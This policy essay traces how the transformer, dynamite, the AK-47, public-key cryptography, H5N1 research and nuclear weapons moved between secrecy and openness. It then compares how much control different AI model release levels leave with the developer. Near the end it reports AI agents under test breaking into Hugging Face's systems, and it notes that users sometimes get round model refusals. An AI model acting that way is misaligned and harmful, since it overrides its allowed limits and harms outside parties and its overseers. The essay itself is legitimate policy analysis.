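The most important example of open publication in AI is the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's leading language models. In June 2017 eight researchers, most of them at Google, described it in the paper *Attention Is All You Need*. They tested it mainly on machine translation.

Most earlier language models processed a sentence one word at a time, carrying forward a summary of what came before. A transformer compares all the words in a passage with one another and calculates how much each should affect the interpretation of the others, a technique called attention. For example, "bank" usually means something different near "river" than near "loan". During training, a chip can make these comparisons for every word at once instead of waiting for the previous word. This made it practical to train much larger models on much more text.

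The paper included the equations and the training settings, and its authors released their code. Their larger model took three and a half days to train on eight graphics chips, which many universities could afford. In 2018 OpenAI, a competitor of Google's, used the design for its first GPT model (the T stands for "transformer").

No official could have classified the transformer paper under the 2009 executive order, because it was a private company's work, and probably none would have wanted to. Physicists in 1939 saw within weeks that fission might lead to a bomb, whereas the transformer looked like an improvement in machine translation. Its security implications became clear only after developers had spent years making the models larger. A government that wanted to keep such a technology secret would have had to recognize its importance long before most of the people working on it did.

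### Cronin's theory of open and closed innovation

Cronin's book *Power to the People*, first published in 2019, offers a general theory of what happens when technology develops in the open. Law, Avant and colleagues (2021) collected three reviews of the book and Cronin's reply in *Roundtable XII-14*. Cronin defines a closed technological revolution as one in which social, political or economic forces restrict access to new technology. Nuclear weapons and radar, for example, needed a lot of capital and were difficult to develop, and governments classified them. In an open revolution, private individuals and groups can buy, use and distribute new technology and invent new purposes for it.

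This distinction concerns who can obtain a technology, while "born secret" and "born open" in the legal sense describe its status in law. Access and legal status usually match, but a technology can be closed simply because it is expensive.

Dynamite is Cronin's main example of open innovation. Alfred Nobel wanted an industrial explosive safer than nitroglycerine and more powerful than gunpowder. Armies had little use for dynamite because it was too unstable for long-range artillery. Nobel tried to control production through patents and his own factories, but competitors brought out as many as 125 varieties. Governments were reluctant to restrict a product that railways and mines depended on. Revolutionaries learned to make small bombs with it, and in 1881 a Russian group used one to kill Tsar Alexander II.

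Cronin also collected data on 1,291 reported bombings. In *Terror and Technology From Dynamite to Drones*, a review of her book, Hammes (2020) reports that the vast majority took place within 150 miles of a factory that made high explosives. This fits her view that terrorism followed the spread of production, but it is not conclusive, because explosives factories were probably built near mines, railways and industrial towns, where many of the labour and political conflicts behind the bombings also took place.

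The AK-47 rifle began as a closed technology. The Soviet army adopted it in 1948, and Stalin kept it so secret that he did not even give it to his North Korean allies in the Korean War. It became widely known in 1956, when newspapers printed a photograph of a Hungarian rebel holding one. Under Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet Union used the rifle to win allies and earn money, and soon China, Egypt, Poland and East Germany were making it too. Yugoslavia copied it without permission.

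Cronin links the AK-47 to the growing success of insurgents. Rebels won 35 percent of their wars against governments between 1900 and 1949 and 55 percent after 1950. She notes that the rifle was not the only reason. The later period also included the end of the European empires and superpower support for many rebel movements. The case is stronger evidence that a state can lose control of a technology by sharing it, because the Soviet Union licensed the rifle but could not control who owned one thirty years later.

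From cases like these, Cronin draws up a list of features that make a technology attractive to violent groups. Hammes summarizes it as follows:

- It is accessible, cheap and simple to use.
- It is easy to carry and conceal.
- It is effective, and useful in many different situations.
- It works with other technologies that magnify its effects.
- It has symbolic power, as the AK-47 does on the flag of Mozambique.
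- People can put it to uses its makers did not expect.

Cronin found that insurgents usually adapt technology that is already common rather than the most advanced available, so a security service that watches only the newest inventions may miss the real threat. For AI, this suggests that a small model that runs on a laptop could matter more to such groups than a larger one in a data centre. According to Jennifer Spindel, one of the reviewers, Cronin thought these groups were unlikely to obtain or adopt full artificial intelligence. That judgement is now outdated on access, since anyone can download a capable model such as GLM 5.2.

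She concludes that governments should regulate the companies that profit from open technology and hold them responsible for telling the public about the risks. She looks for a middle way between authoritarian control and what she regards as American neglect. She again uses dynamite as historical evidence. Regulation helped to reduce bombings in Europe in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, while the United States failed to regulate and had 216 bombings by anarchists and unionists between 1867 and 1934.

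This comparison supports regulation only weakly, because Europe and America differed in many other ways. Hammes notes that the American bombings continued until the government dealt with the social grievances behind them. Dynamite was also easier to regulate than software is, because it was made in factories, moved by road and rail, and used up in the explosion. Anyone who has a model's weights can copy them at almost no cost, so there may be no factory or dealer to license after the first release.

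### Avant's objections and Cronin's reply

Deborah Avant, a political scientist who reviewed the book for Law and colleagues, praised its history but found the theory less persuasive. Her main objection is that nearly all the features on Cronin's list also make a technology useful for good purposes. A cheap, simple and portable tool with many uses helps a climate campaigner or someone writing an app to contain an epidemic as well as a terrorist. Regulation that targets those features could therefore block the benefits along with the harm. Avant agrees with Cronin that regulation is not strangulation, but points out that it is hard to regulate without strangling when policymakers lack technical knowledge, as Cronin admits they do.

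Avant also objects that Cronin treats states mainly as a source of order. States use new technology to do harm too. Her example is targeted killings by drone, which many observers consider contrary to international humanitarian law. Narrow interests can also capture a regulator. She would give a larger role to bodies that bring together companies, academics and civil society groups.

Cronin replied that her book aimed to explain how non-state groups innovate, so harm by states was not its main subject. She added that it does describe government abuses, including the Soviet army's killing of Hungarian insurgents in 1956, and that it does not claim that only states can govern technology.

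The reply deals reasonably well with the charge that Cronin trusts states too much, but it does not directly answer the objection about beneficial uses, which is more serious for AI. Her list can help predict which technologies will reach violent groups, but it cannot show whether making them harder to get would make the world safer, because that depends on how much everyone else gains from them, including people who defend against attacks.

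### How frontier AI became a company secret

Unlike the AK-47, which started out closed and became open, the most capable AI models have become less open, and no government ordered this. According to Stanford HAI, about as many notable models in 2020 came with openly available training code as without it. In 2025, developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models and released it as open source for four.

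Developers also used to publish basic facts about their models. OpenAI disclosed in 2020 that GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters (roughly the number of weights), and Google disclosed in 2022 that PaLM had 540 billion. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic no longer disclose the number of parameters, the amount of training data or the length of training for several of their most resource-intensive recent models. According to Fudan University's summary of the Stanford report, the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much developers disclose, fell from 58 to 40.

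In 2025, developers released 45 of the 95 notable models through an application programming interface (API), which lets customers' software send requests to a model on the developer's computers. This was the most common release method. The second most common was to publish the weights with no restrictions on their use, as several Chinese companies do, so the field as a whole has not closed. But even developers who publish weights usually keep their training code private, so outsiders can run these models but can't reproduce them.

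One reason for the change is money. When a model took a few days to train on eight chips, a company lost little by publishing it, and its researchers gained credit. But publishing the weights of a model that requires billions of dollars of hardware to train gives competitors the product of that investment. Safety is another reason. In its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI cited both competition and safety when it declined to describe the model's size, hardware or training method. Outsiders can't easily tell how much each reason counts, because both lead a company to publish less.

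This secrecy began after the foundations of the field had been published. Google cannot withdraw the transformer paper, and every competitor can still build on it. Companies now mostly protect their model weights and the improvements they have made since they stopped publishing.

### How a company's secret differs from a state's

Governments do not normally let the public try out a classified weapon, but millions of people use closed AI models without access to the weights. The developer can also monitor their requests. Spindel observes that Nobel had no information about who used his dynamite, whereas drones made by the Chinese company DJI sent their location back to the manufacturer whenever someone flew them. A closed model is more like the drone in this respect, and an open-weight model is more like dynamite.

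Proprietary secrecy also differs from state secrecy in who decides and why. Congress and officials keep information secret because they judge that disclosure could harm national security. An AI company's managers do not have to show that publication would be dangerous. They can withhold a harmless model because it is profitable, or publish a risky one to attract users and developers.

Outside checks on a company's decision are weaker too. The checks on state secrecy are far from perfect, but *The Progressive* could argue its case before a judge, and members of Congress could question the officials who had tried to stop it. A researcher who thinks a company is hiding a problem with its model generally has no comparable way to challenge the company. Stanford HAI warns that the loss of openness makes it harder for outside researchers to reproduce results, audit how companies develop models and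 check safety claims. Government officials know what is in their own classified files, but unless a law or a contract requires disclosure, they know only what a company chooses to tell them about an unreleased model.

The two kinds of secrecy also end differently. Officials must consider the risk before they release Restricted Data, whereas a company can publish its weights when its strategy changes, without asking anyone whether the danger has passed. A company can also lose its secret involuntarily, because American trade secret law prohibits theft but allows competitors to make the same discovery independently. A competitor that trains an equally powerful model on its own can therefore publish that model's weights. On the broad reading of the Atomic Energy Act, by contrast, a second student who works out a bomb design alone is bound by the same secrecy as the first.

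## Whether secrecy can be imposed on research that began in the open

A field that began in the open can become secret, at least for a while. American physicists made research on nuclear fission secret in 1940, little more than a year after the discovery of fission was published, and the Army kept it secret until the end of World War II. Officials have since tried to restrict cryptography (the study of codes and ciphers) and parts of virology, with much less success.

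### A secret that academics rediscovered

Until the 1970s, people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, which they used both to encrypt and to decrypt them. An embassy could send its key by courier, but two strangers on a computer network had no safe way to agree on one. Public-key cryptography gives each person two related keys instead. The House Committee on Government Operations printed a comparison of this system to a mailbox with two combinations. The owner tells everyone the combination for putting messages in and keeps secret the one for taking them out.

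RSA, the best-known version, relies on the fact that multiplying two large primes is easy, while finding the primes from their product is extremely hard. Real keys have hundreds of digits, but small numbers show how it works. Suppose the recipient picks the primes 3 and 11 and publishes their product, 33, along with an exponent, which here is also 3. To send her the number 4, a stranger cubes it to get 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. To undo this, the recipient needs a private number that, multiplied by the exponent, leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1), or 20. She can find one, 7, because she knows the primes. She raises 31 to the seventh power, divides by 33 and gets the remainder 4. An eavesdropper would have to find the primes first. Anyone with a computer can use the method after reading a page or two about it.

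James Ellis, a mathematician at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, proposed the general idea of public-key encryption in a secret report in 1970. His colleague Clifford Cocks found essentially the RSA method in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found a related technique in 1974. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the general idea and a technique much like Williamson's. A year later Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found RSA, named after their initials. Diffie and Hellman knew nothing of the British work, according to the Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*. GCHQ disclosed it only in December 1997, a few days after Ellis died, according to Schneier (1998) in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*. Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*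 reported that Diffie accepted the claim of parallel invention.

GCHQ kept its papers secret for up to 27 years, but its lead over the academics lasted only two to six years, depending on the discovery. Secrecy may have been useful during those years, but it could not stop people who had never seen the papers from having the same ideas.

### Patents, grants and voluntary review

The US National Security Agency (NSA) breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. One of its internal histories records that it regarded Diffie and Hellman's technique as classified, although it accepted that they had used no classified material. Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director at the time, worried that published academic research on cryptography might prompt foreign governments to replace ciphers that the NSA could break. He also worried that it might help foreign codebreakers by revealing principles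 behind America's own ciphers. In a 1978 interview with the journal *Science*, Inman indicated that he would like powers similar to those in the Atomic Energy Act.

Congress had passed no such law for cryptography, so the NSA used the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. The act requires the patent office to order that an invention be kept secret if the head of a defence agency believes disclosure would harm national security, even if the inventor is a private citizen. The House Committee on Government Operations counted 4,109 secrecy orders in force at the start of 1978, on inventions of all kinds.

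That April the NSA obtained a secrecy order against George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee who had applied for a patent on a cipher device. After the press took up the case, a panel of senior NSA staff found the order unjustified. Inman called it a bureaucratic error, because the material had already appeared in the open literature. A second order that year covered a device for scrambling radio conversations, invented by Carl Nicolai and three others. The NSA's reviewers disagreed about this order, and Inman personally approved it on the principle that doubtful cases should be decided in favour of security.

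The Act applies only to people who seek a patent, and it is useless once an invention is public. Inman himself said that if Davida had published in an academic journal, there would have been no question of a secrecy order. The Act is therefore a poor tool for stopping ideas from spreading, because it does not restrain inventors who publish without seeking a patent. By 1980 the NSA had only seven orders in force, six of them on inventions more than forty years old.

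Research grants gave the NSA another way to influence academics. In 1977 two of its officials told the National Science Foundation, which funds much university research, that a presidential directive gave the NSA control over cryptographic work. Foundation staff replied that they had already checked and that no such directive covered research. Three years later Inman wrote to the Foundation about grant proposals from Adleman and Rivest. According to the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), the NSA had decided that publishing the probable results openly would seriously damage national security, and it proposed that the two men ask it for support. Adleman said he would not take the NSA's money. He worried that the agency might classify his work and cut off his funds if he objected.

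Inman also sought an agreement with the universities. A study group of academics and an NSA lawyer first met in March 1980. The lawyer asked the others to accept provisionally that public cryptography could sometimes endanger national security, since he could not show them the evidence. They voted 7–1 to consider a system of prior restraint. Under the plan they drafted that autumn, authors would voluntarily send papers on a narrow range of topics to the NSA before publication. If the NSA objected and the author disagreed, a five-member committee with security clearances would advise on whether the government should try to stop the paper. Landau's *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency* reports that the NSA obtained an agreement on prior review, and describes it as the end of mathematicians' freedom from restraint.

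In practice the review restrained only those who chose to cooperate. In 1989 Xerox agreed, at the NSA's request, not to publish a paper on ciphers by its researcher Ralph Merkle. Someone who had received a copy for review passed it on, and it soon appeared in an internet discussion group.

Inman's proposal was more careful than his critics sometimes acknowledged. He wanted any compulsory limits to cover only a small core of information, with the burden of proof on the government, review by a court and compensation for people who lost money. He also told Congress in 1980 that government researchers had already examined every idea the academics had produced, usually some years earlier. GCHQ's later disclosure made this claim more believable, at least for public-key cryptography, but it also weakens the case for secrecy. If outsiders regularly reach the government's discoveries without help,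 keeping those discoveries secret only delays their spread. The House committee found "no shred of evidence" that private ideas in cryptography were born classified.

### The 1985 directive on fundamental research

Security officials also came into conflict with scientists outside cryptography. In February 1980 the Commerce Department tried to bar foreign scientists from a California conference on computer technology. Officials treated a talk given inside the United States as a possible export if the audience included foreigners, according to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). They feared that the Soviet Union was using American science to build weapons.

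In September 1985 President Reagan set a general policy in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). It defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely, as opposed to proprietary research and industrial development. Under the directive, the results of fundamental research should remain unrestricted as far as possible. If national security requires control over such research when it is federally funded and done at a university or laboratory, the government must use classification to control it. Officials may restrict unclassified fundamental research only if a statute provides for it. The George W. Bush administration reaffirmed the directive in 2001.

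The directive gives scientists a clear rule, since a project is either classified or free. It rules out the informal pressure that the NSA had put on Davida's colleagues, when officials treated unclassified work as half secret. But a president can replace the directive without asking Congress, and it allows restrictions under existing laws, including export-control law and the Atomic Energy Act. It also gives companies little protection. A university team's paper on a new way to train AI models would normally count as fundamental research, but a training method that a company keeps to itself would not.

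### Encryption software and the Bernstein case

Export controls became the main American restriction on cryptography in the 1990s. The State Department listed strong encryption software as a munition, so a company needed a licence to sell it abroad. Officials generally approved mass-market products only if their keys were short, typically 40 bits, so American software companies often made a strong version for customers at home and a weak one for everyone else. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough that in 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, found a key in eight days by trying the possibilities on his institution's computers. A 128-bit key has about 300 trillion trillion times as many values.

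The export rules were hard to apply to encryption code, which could also be printed on paper. In 1994 the State Department allowed the export of a textbook containing the source code of several ciphers but not of a floppy disk with the same code, even though a foreign reader could type in the code from the book.

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, called Snuffle, and a paper explaining it. In 1992 he asked the State Department whether he needed a licence, and it said he did. He sued in 1995. Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled in 1996 that source code is speech under the First Amendment. Later that year she ruled that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The government moved most encryption to the Commerce Department's export rules, and in 1997 she found those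 unconstitutional too.

In May 1999 a federal appeals panel agreed with her, two to one. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to one another, much as mathematicians use equations, and that the rules let officials refuse or delay a licence without firm limits or proper court review. The dissenting judge saw source code mainly as a tool for controlling a computer, and thought restricting its export was closer to regulating a device than to censoring a book. The question was difficult because most programs both express ideas and control a computer.

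The full appeals court then withdrew the panel's decision and agreed to rehear the case, but the government rewrote the rules before the rehearing. From January 2000, companies could sell most mass-market encryption abroad after a technical review, and programmers could post source code publicly if they notified the government. A judge dismissed the rest of Bernstein's case in 2003, after the government said it did not intend to enforce the rules against him. The case left no binding appeals court decision, although it is famous for establishing that code is speech. Another appeals court held in 2000, in *Junger v. Daley*, that the First Amendment protects source code, but it did not decide whether the export rules were valid.

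The litigation was only one reason for the change. Banks and online shops needed strong encryption, and foreign companies were willing to sell it. Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products made outside the United States in 1999, in 35 countries. Export controls had probably kept much of the world's everyday software easier to spy on for several years, which helped the NSA, but they did not keep the knowledge from foreign governments. They also left a weakness in later software. In 2015 security researchers showed that attackers could trick many web browsers into using the old export-grade keys, because developers had never removed support for them.

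### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two teams submitted papers on H5N1 bird flu, one led by Ron Fouchier at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and the other by Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely passed from person to person. Both teams reported altered viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as a stand-in for humans. The US National Institutes of Health had helped fund the work, and no one had classified it.

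The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, an advisory body made up mostly of outside experts, to review the papers. In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. It had never before asked for such omissions. Officials were meanwhile supposed to find a way to give the full papers to scientists and health authorities who needed them.

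This was a third option between classifying research and leaving it unrestricted, and the government had no ready legal means of carrying it out. The journals, *Science* and *Nature*, held the papers while officials looked for a way to do so, and flu researchers voluntarily paused similar experiments. In February 2012 a World Health Organization meeting, attended mostly by flu specialists, concluded that publishing the full papers after a delay would be better for public health than publishing shortened versions soon.

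The board reversed itself at the end of March, voting unanimously to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full and 12–6 to publish Fouchier's. It said the revised papers did not appear to contain information that would immediately enable someone to endanger public health or national security. The authors had also clarified their results, including how dangerous the viruses were to ferrets. The board had heard new evidence that the findings could help countries monitor the virus in birds, and it was concerned that withholding them would damage international cooperation. The Dutch government insisted that Fouchier obtain an export licence before submitting his final version, and granted him one in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, both with their methods.

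The board's first judgement may have been right despite the reversal. A third of the voting members still opposed publishing Fouchier's paper, and the harm they feared could take many years to appear. But the board was asked too late, because Fouchier had already described his findings at a conference in September 2011, and reviewers and colleagues had seen the manuscripts. The American government later put more effort into deciding which experiments to support. It paused funding for some research of this kind in 2014 and resumed it in 2017, with a special review required before funding was awarded. A funder can refuse to pay for an experiment without censoring anyone, though this has no effect on laboratories that get their money elsewhere.

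### When secrecy holds

These cases and the nuclear one suggest four conditions under which a government can keep a field secret for long enough to matter. The first is that few people can make the discovery independently. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) shows how quickly this can change. Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and only one other person, the Soviet physicist Lev Landau, is known to have had the idea in the next five years. After news of fission became public in January 1939, three more physicists reached it independently within about a week. Keeping the chain reaction secret was therefore feasible before fission was known but close to hopeless afterwards.

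Secrecy is also easier to impose if the technology needs an input that others can be kept from getting. Enriching uranium took about 60 percent of the Manhattan Project's budget, by Ord's account, so a country that knew the physics still faced a huge industrial task. Uranium ore was harder to control. The United States and Britain held about 90 percent of the world's high-grade ore by the end of the war, but low-grade ore is too common for anyone to keep it from others indefinitely.

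Skill can work like an excludable input, because it doesn't travel with a document. Montgomery's *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* describes how the Pakistani engineer A.Q. Khan stole European centrifuge plans and later supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. The plans were incomplete and did not explain why the designers had chosen particular materials and dimensions. Montgomery cites an estimate that Pakistan took about six years to develop its centrifuge, while countries that designed simpler machines themselves took an average of two. He concludes that the leak slowed the spread of nuclear weapons overall, partly because everyone in the network used the same parts, which intelligence agencies learned to track. This is a bold conclusion, since North Korea did eventually make good use of a Pakistani design. Still, the case shows that people can possess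 a secret and be unable to use it.

The third condition is that civilians have little use for the technology. Few civilians wanted a bomb, whereas banks wanted encryption and health ministries wanted warning of flu pandemics. Civilian demand creates companies and researchers who will oppose secrecy, and foreign suppliers who profit from it.

Finally, control is easier if inspectors can tell military from civilian use. Vaynman and Volpe studied this in arms control agreements rather than in secrecy, but the problem is similar, since a government that cannot tell the two uses apart has to restrict both or neither. They compared 24 military technologies by how easy it is to distinguish military from civilian use and how widely armies and economies use the technology. Agreements almost always failed when the two uses were hard to distinguish and the technology was widely used. States then needed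 intrusive inspections to catch cheating, but feared that the inspectors would learn too much about everything else. Modern biotechnology is in this group. It has a treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, but the treaty has serious verification problems.

| Condition | Nuclear weapons | Public-key cryptography | H5N1 research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few independent discoverers | Until fission became public | No: GCHQ and two American university teams | No: two teams in the same year |
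| Excludable input | Yes: fissile material | No: any computer is enough | Partly: skilled staff and secure laboratories |
| Little civilian demand | Yes, apart from reactors | No: banking and online trade | No: vaccines and disease monitoring |
| Military use easy to tell apart | Only with inspections | No | No |
| What restriction achieved | A delay of some years | A lead of two to six years, then weaker software abroad | A delay of several months |

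Nuclear technology does not meet all four conditions. Vaynman and Volpe class its civilian and military uses as hard to distinguish, because the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or for a bomb. States accepted inspections anyway, since nuclear plants are separate from the rest of the economy and an inspector learns little there about tanks or aircraft. Even so, the delay was limited. Britain tested a bomb in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. Ord reports a common estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union one to two years, which suggests that perfect American security would have postponed the Soviet test of 1949 only to about 1951.

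### The dispute over AI and the bomb

Some people who build AI have compared it to nuclear technology. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has cited the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, as an example for AI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI has called for an agency on the same scale. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, argue that the comparison is mistaken because AI differs from nuclear technology in three ways.

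AI is far more general than nuclear fission. Nuclear power provides less than a tenth of the world's energy, and weapons are still the most important use of fission in world politics. AI is useful in almost every industry, and most of its military uses, such as planning and logistics, are not weapons. In terms of the conditions above, civilian demand for AI is therefore very strong, and there is little prospect of separating military systems from civilian ones. Vaynman and Volpe likewise expect arms control to be difficult for AI because its military and civilian uses are hard to distinguish and it will be widely used.

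Horowitz and Kahn also think that no input to AI is as easy to keep from others as plutonium or enriched uranium. They accept that chips come closest, since one Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates production of the most advanced ones and depends on machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. But they point to reports of large-scale smuggling into China, expect Chinese companies to catch up in time, and note that better algorithms can reduce the need for chips.

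Their remaining difference concerns strategic value. A country either has nuclear weapons or it doesn't, and even an old, crude bomb changes how other countries treat its owner. The value of AI rises gradually with performance, as the value of engines and aircraft did. Horowitz and Kahn accept that a breakthrough to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, might give its creator a lasting advantage, but they regard the idea as unproven.

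This last difference also gives a reason for control. If any bomb is decisive, a policy that delays a rival by two years has failed once the two years are over, but if value depends on performance, keeping a rival two years behind is useful for as long as the gap lasts. Horowitz and Kahn agree that export controls can gain time. They object to the belief that controls can keep a technology from rivals permanently, which most defenders of secrecy don't need to claim.

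In *AI and the A-bomb*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Klyman and Piliero (2024) see some merit in comparing AI with nuclear weapons. Both technologies require finite physical inputs, and the United States and China together control more than two-thirds of the computing power. They think the comparison fails on most other points. It is fairly easy to notice reactors and centrifuges moving across a border, but harder to notice a model, which is a file. Governments have no monopoly on the chips, talent or knowledge needed for AI. No special setting separates a harmful AI system from a harmless one, so the same model might help a chemist find a drug and a terrorist make a nerve agent.

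Klyman and Piliero also say that nuclear technology has a sharp line between civil and military programmes. This is hard to reconcile with Vaynman and Volpe's finding, but the two pairs are describing different things. The line is fairly clear for materials, because a power station can run without bomb-grade uranium. It is much less clear for an enrichment plant, where inspectors have to check what the operators are making. AI lacks even the clearer line, so it does differ from nuclear technology, but by less than Klyman and Piliero suggest.

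Defenders of the nuclear comparison can fairly point out that, although the foundations of AI are public, training a frontier model still takes huge numbers of scarce chips and very large sums of money. A handful of American companies own most of the world's AI computing power. A graduate student who has read every published paper on transformers is in much the same position as John Aristotle Phillips, who had a bomb design but no plutonium. Smugglers do get around chip controls, but bringing in thousands of chips falls short of building a system the size of Colossus. Only a few developers could therefore build the next most powerful model, and they depend on chips that governments can withhold.

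This reply works for training but fails once a developer publishes the weights, since people who download them do not need the chips that trained the model. They also do not need most of the skill that Khan's customers lacked, because they have a working product instead of a set of plans. Klyman and Piliero similarly think governments can limit who builds the most advanced models, but that it will be next to impossible to stop a model from spreading afterwards.

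A government that wanted to impose secrecy on frontier AI would therefore have to act before release, and could expect to gain time, perhaps not much, rather than permanent control. Ord estimates that even a developer as secure as Los Alamos would lose its key ideas to rivals between two months and two years after a breakthrough. He based this on the bomb programmes, where Soviet spies had unusual advantages, so secrets might last longer than he estimates. But rivals can learn that a technology works without spying. Governments hesitated to pay for a bomb in the early 1940s partly because nobody knew whether it could work, and Hiroshima removed that doubt. A company that sells access to a closed model similarly shows competitors what is possible, which can persuade them that the chips are worth buying.

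## Degrees of release for an AI model and the control each one leaves

A developer can keep a model to itself, let outsiders use it while the weights stay on computers the developer controls, give the weights only to selected people, or let everyone download them. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, arranged the options on a scale of six levels, from fully closed to fully open. She describes every level as a compromise, because limiting access to reduce misuse also concentrates power in the company that holds the model.

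The most important controls to compare across the options are the developer's ability to monitor what people do with its model, refuse particular requests, update the model for everyone, and withdraw it.

| Who has access | Monitor | Refuse | Update | Withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's staff only | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Vetted users, through a service | Yes | Yes, with fewer limits for trusted users | Yes | Yes |
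| The public, through a service | Yes, but among a great many users | Yes, though some users get round it | Yes | Yes |
| Approved recipients of the weights | Only what recipients report | Only when they apply | Only if recipients install it | By contract, unless the weights leak |
| Anyone, with public weights | No | No | Only if users install it | No |
| Anyone, with weights, data and code | No | No | Only if users install it | No |

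*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) credits the researcher Toby Shevlane with the idea of "structured access", in which a developer keeps control of a model by offering it only through its own interface.

### Internal use only

A developer has the most control over a model that only its own staff use. It can record every request, and it can change or delete the model at any time without affecting customers.

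Internal use can still harm outsiders. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing website. OpenAI then paused its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access, and reviewed each type of work separately. The company says its stricter security standards have delayed research and cost a great deal. But it was able to stop the models, which it could not have done if other people had been running them on their own machines.

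This control lasts only as long as the weights stay secret. A thief who copied them could run the model without the developer monitoring it, as if the weights were public.

### Vetted users: Claude Mythos and GPT-6 Astra

A developer can also give access only to a small number of outsiders it has checked. In April 2026 Anthropic said it would offer a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to a handpicked group of technology and cybersecurity companies, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The model was unusually good at finding software flaws, which attackers can exploit and defenders can repair. The programme, Project Glasswing, was meant to give defenders a head start. It had about 50 initial partners, according to Davison's *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (2026).

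Partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). The figure comes from Anthropic, which has a product to sell, and the vulnerabilities have not necessarily been fixed. But even a fraction of that number would be a substantial benefit from a model that the public could not use.

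In October Anthropic merged Glasswing with another programme and set up three tiers:

- Defense Access covers work such as investigating break-ins and analysing malicious software. Individual researchers can apply if they have a record of reporting vulnerabilities.
- Red Team Access adds simulated attacks on systems that the user has permission to test. Only organizations can apply.
- Specialized Access has the fewest limits. It is for a small group of organizations that test critical systems such as power grids and flight systems, and CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Anthropic vets each of them together with the US government.

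Anthropic tested the tiers on another of its models, Claude Opus 5.5, which attempted ten multistage hacking challenges five times each at each tier. The safeguards for ordinary users blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. The Defense Access safeguards blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. The Red Team Access safeguards blocked none, and the model completed 34. The model was the same each time, so the differences came from the safeguards, which Anthropic can change at any time.

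This arrangement also lets a developer sell one model to two groups. According to Quick Online Tips' *What Is Claude Mythos?* (2026), the paid product Claude Fable is the same model as Mythos, but it sends sensitive requests about cybersecurity and biology to a less capable Opus model. Both Fable and Mythos had reached version 5.2 by November 2026.

OpenAI took a similar approach with GPT-6 Astra. Under its safety rules, OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. Astra was the first model to receive this rating, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported in September. Fortune (2026) reported that only a handful of partners would get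 its full cyber capabilities, although OpenAI planned to make the rest of the model widely available.

OpenAI runs its vetted access through a programme called Daybreak. It recommends the Blue tier for most defenders and reserves the Red tier for work such as testing whether an attack on a known flaw succeeds. In August, Blue customers could use an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, without its system-level cyber guardrails, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). But for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI keeps the standard safeguards for Blue customers and relaxes them only for those with Red approval.

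On 5 November OpenAI launched GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for security research (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model*). According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*, OpenAI monitors customers' cyber work, checks whether the model's behaviour matches what the customer has permission to do, and by default accepts requests from other software only if they come from approved networks.

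Vetting has weaknesses. A developer can check a company more easily than each of its employees, and a hacker might steal an approved customer's login. Strict rules also shut out people with good reasons for access, such as an independent researcher who wants to run simulated attacks. The developer also has a financial incentive to approve applicants. Fortune reports that OpenAI sees sales for cyber defence as a critical source of revenue. However, if a developer approves the wrong applicant, it can close the account.

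### Public access through a service

Most people use closed models through a website or an API. The developer still has all four kinds of control, but millions of strangers are harder to monitor than fifty companies. A request to find the flaws in a program looks much the same whether it comes from the program's owner or an attacker. Some users also get around the model's refusals. When the developer notices, it can strengthen the safeguards for everyone at once.

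Withdrawing a service prevents further use but does not undo what people have already done with it. A criminal who obtained working attack software from it still has that software after losing the account.

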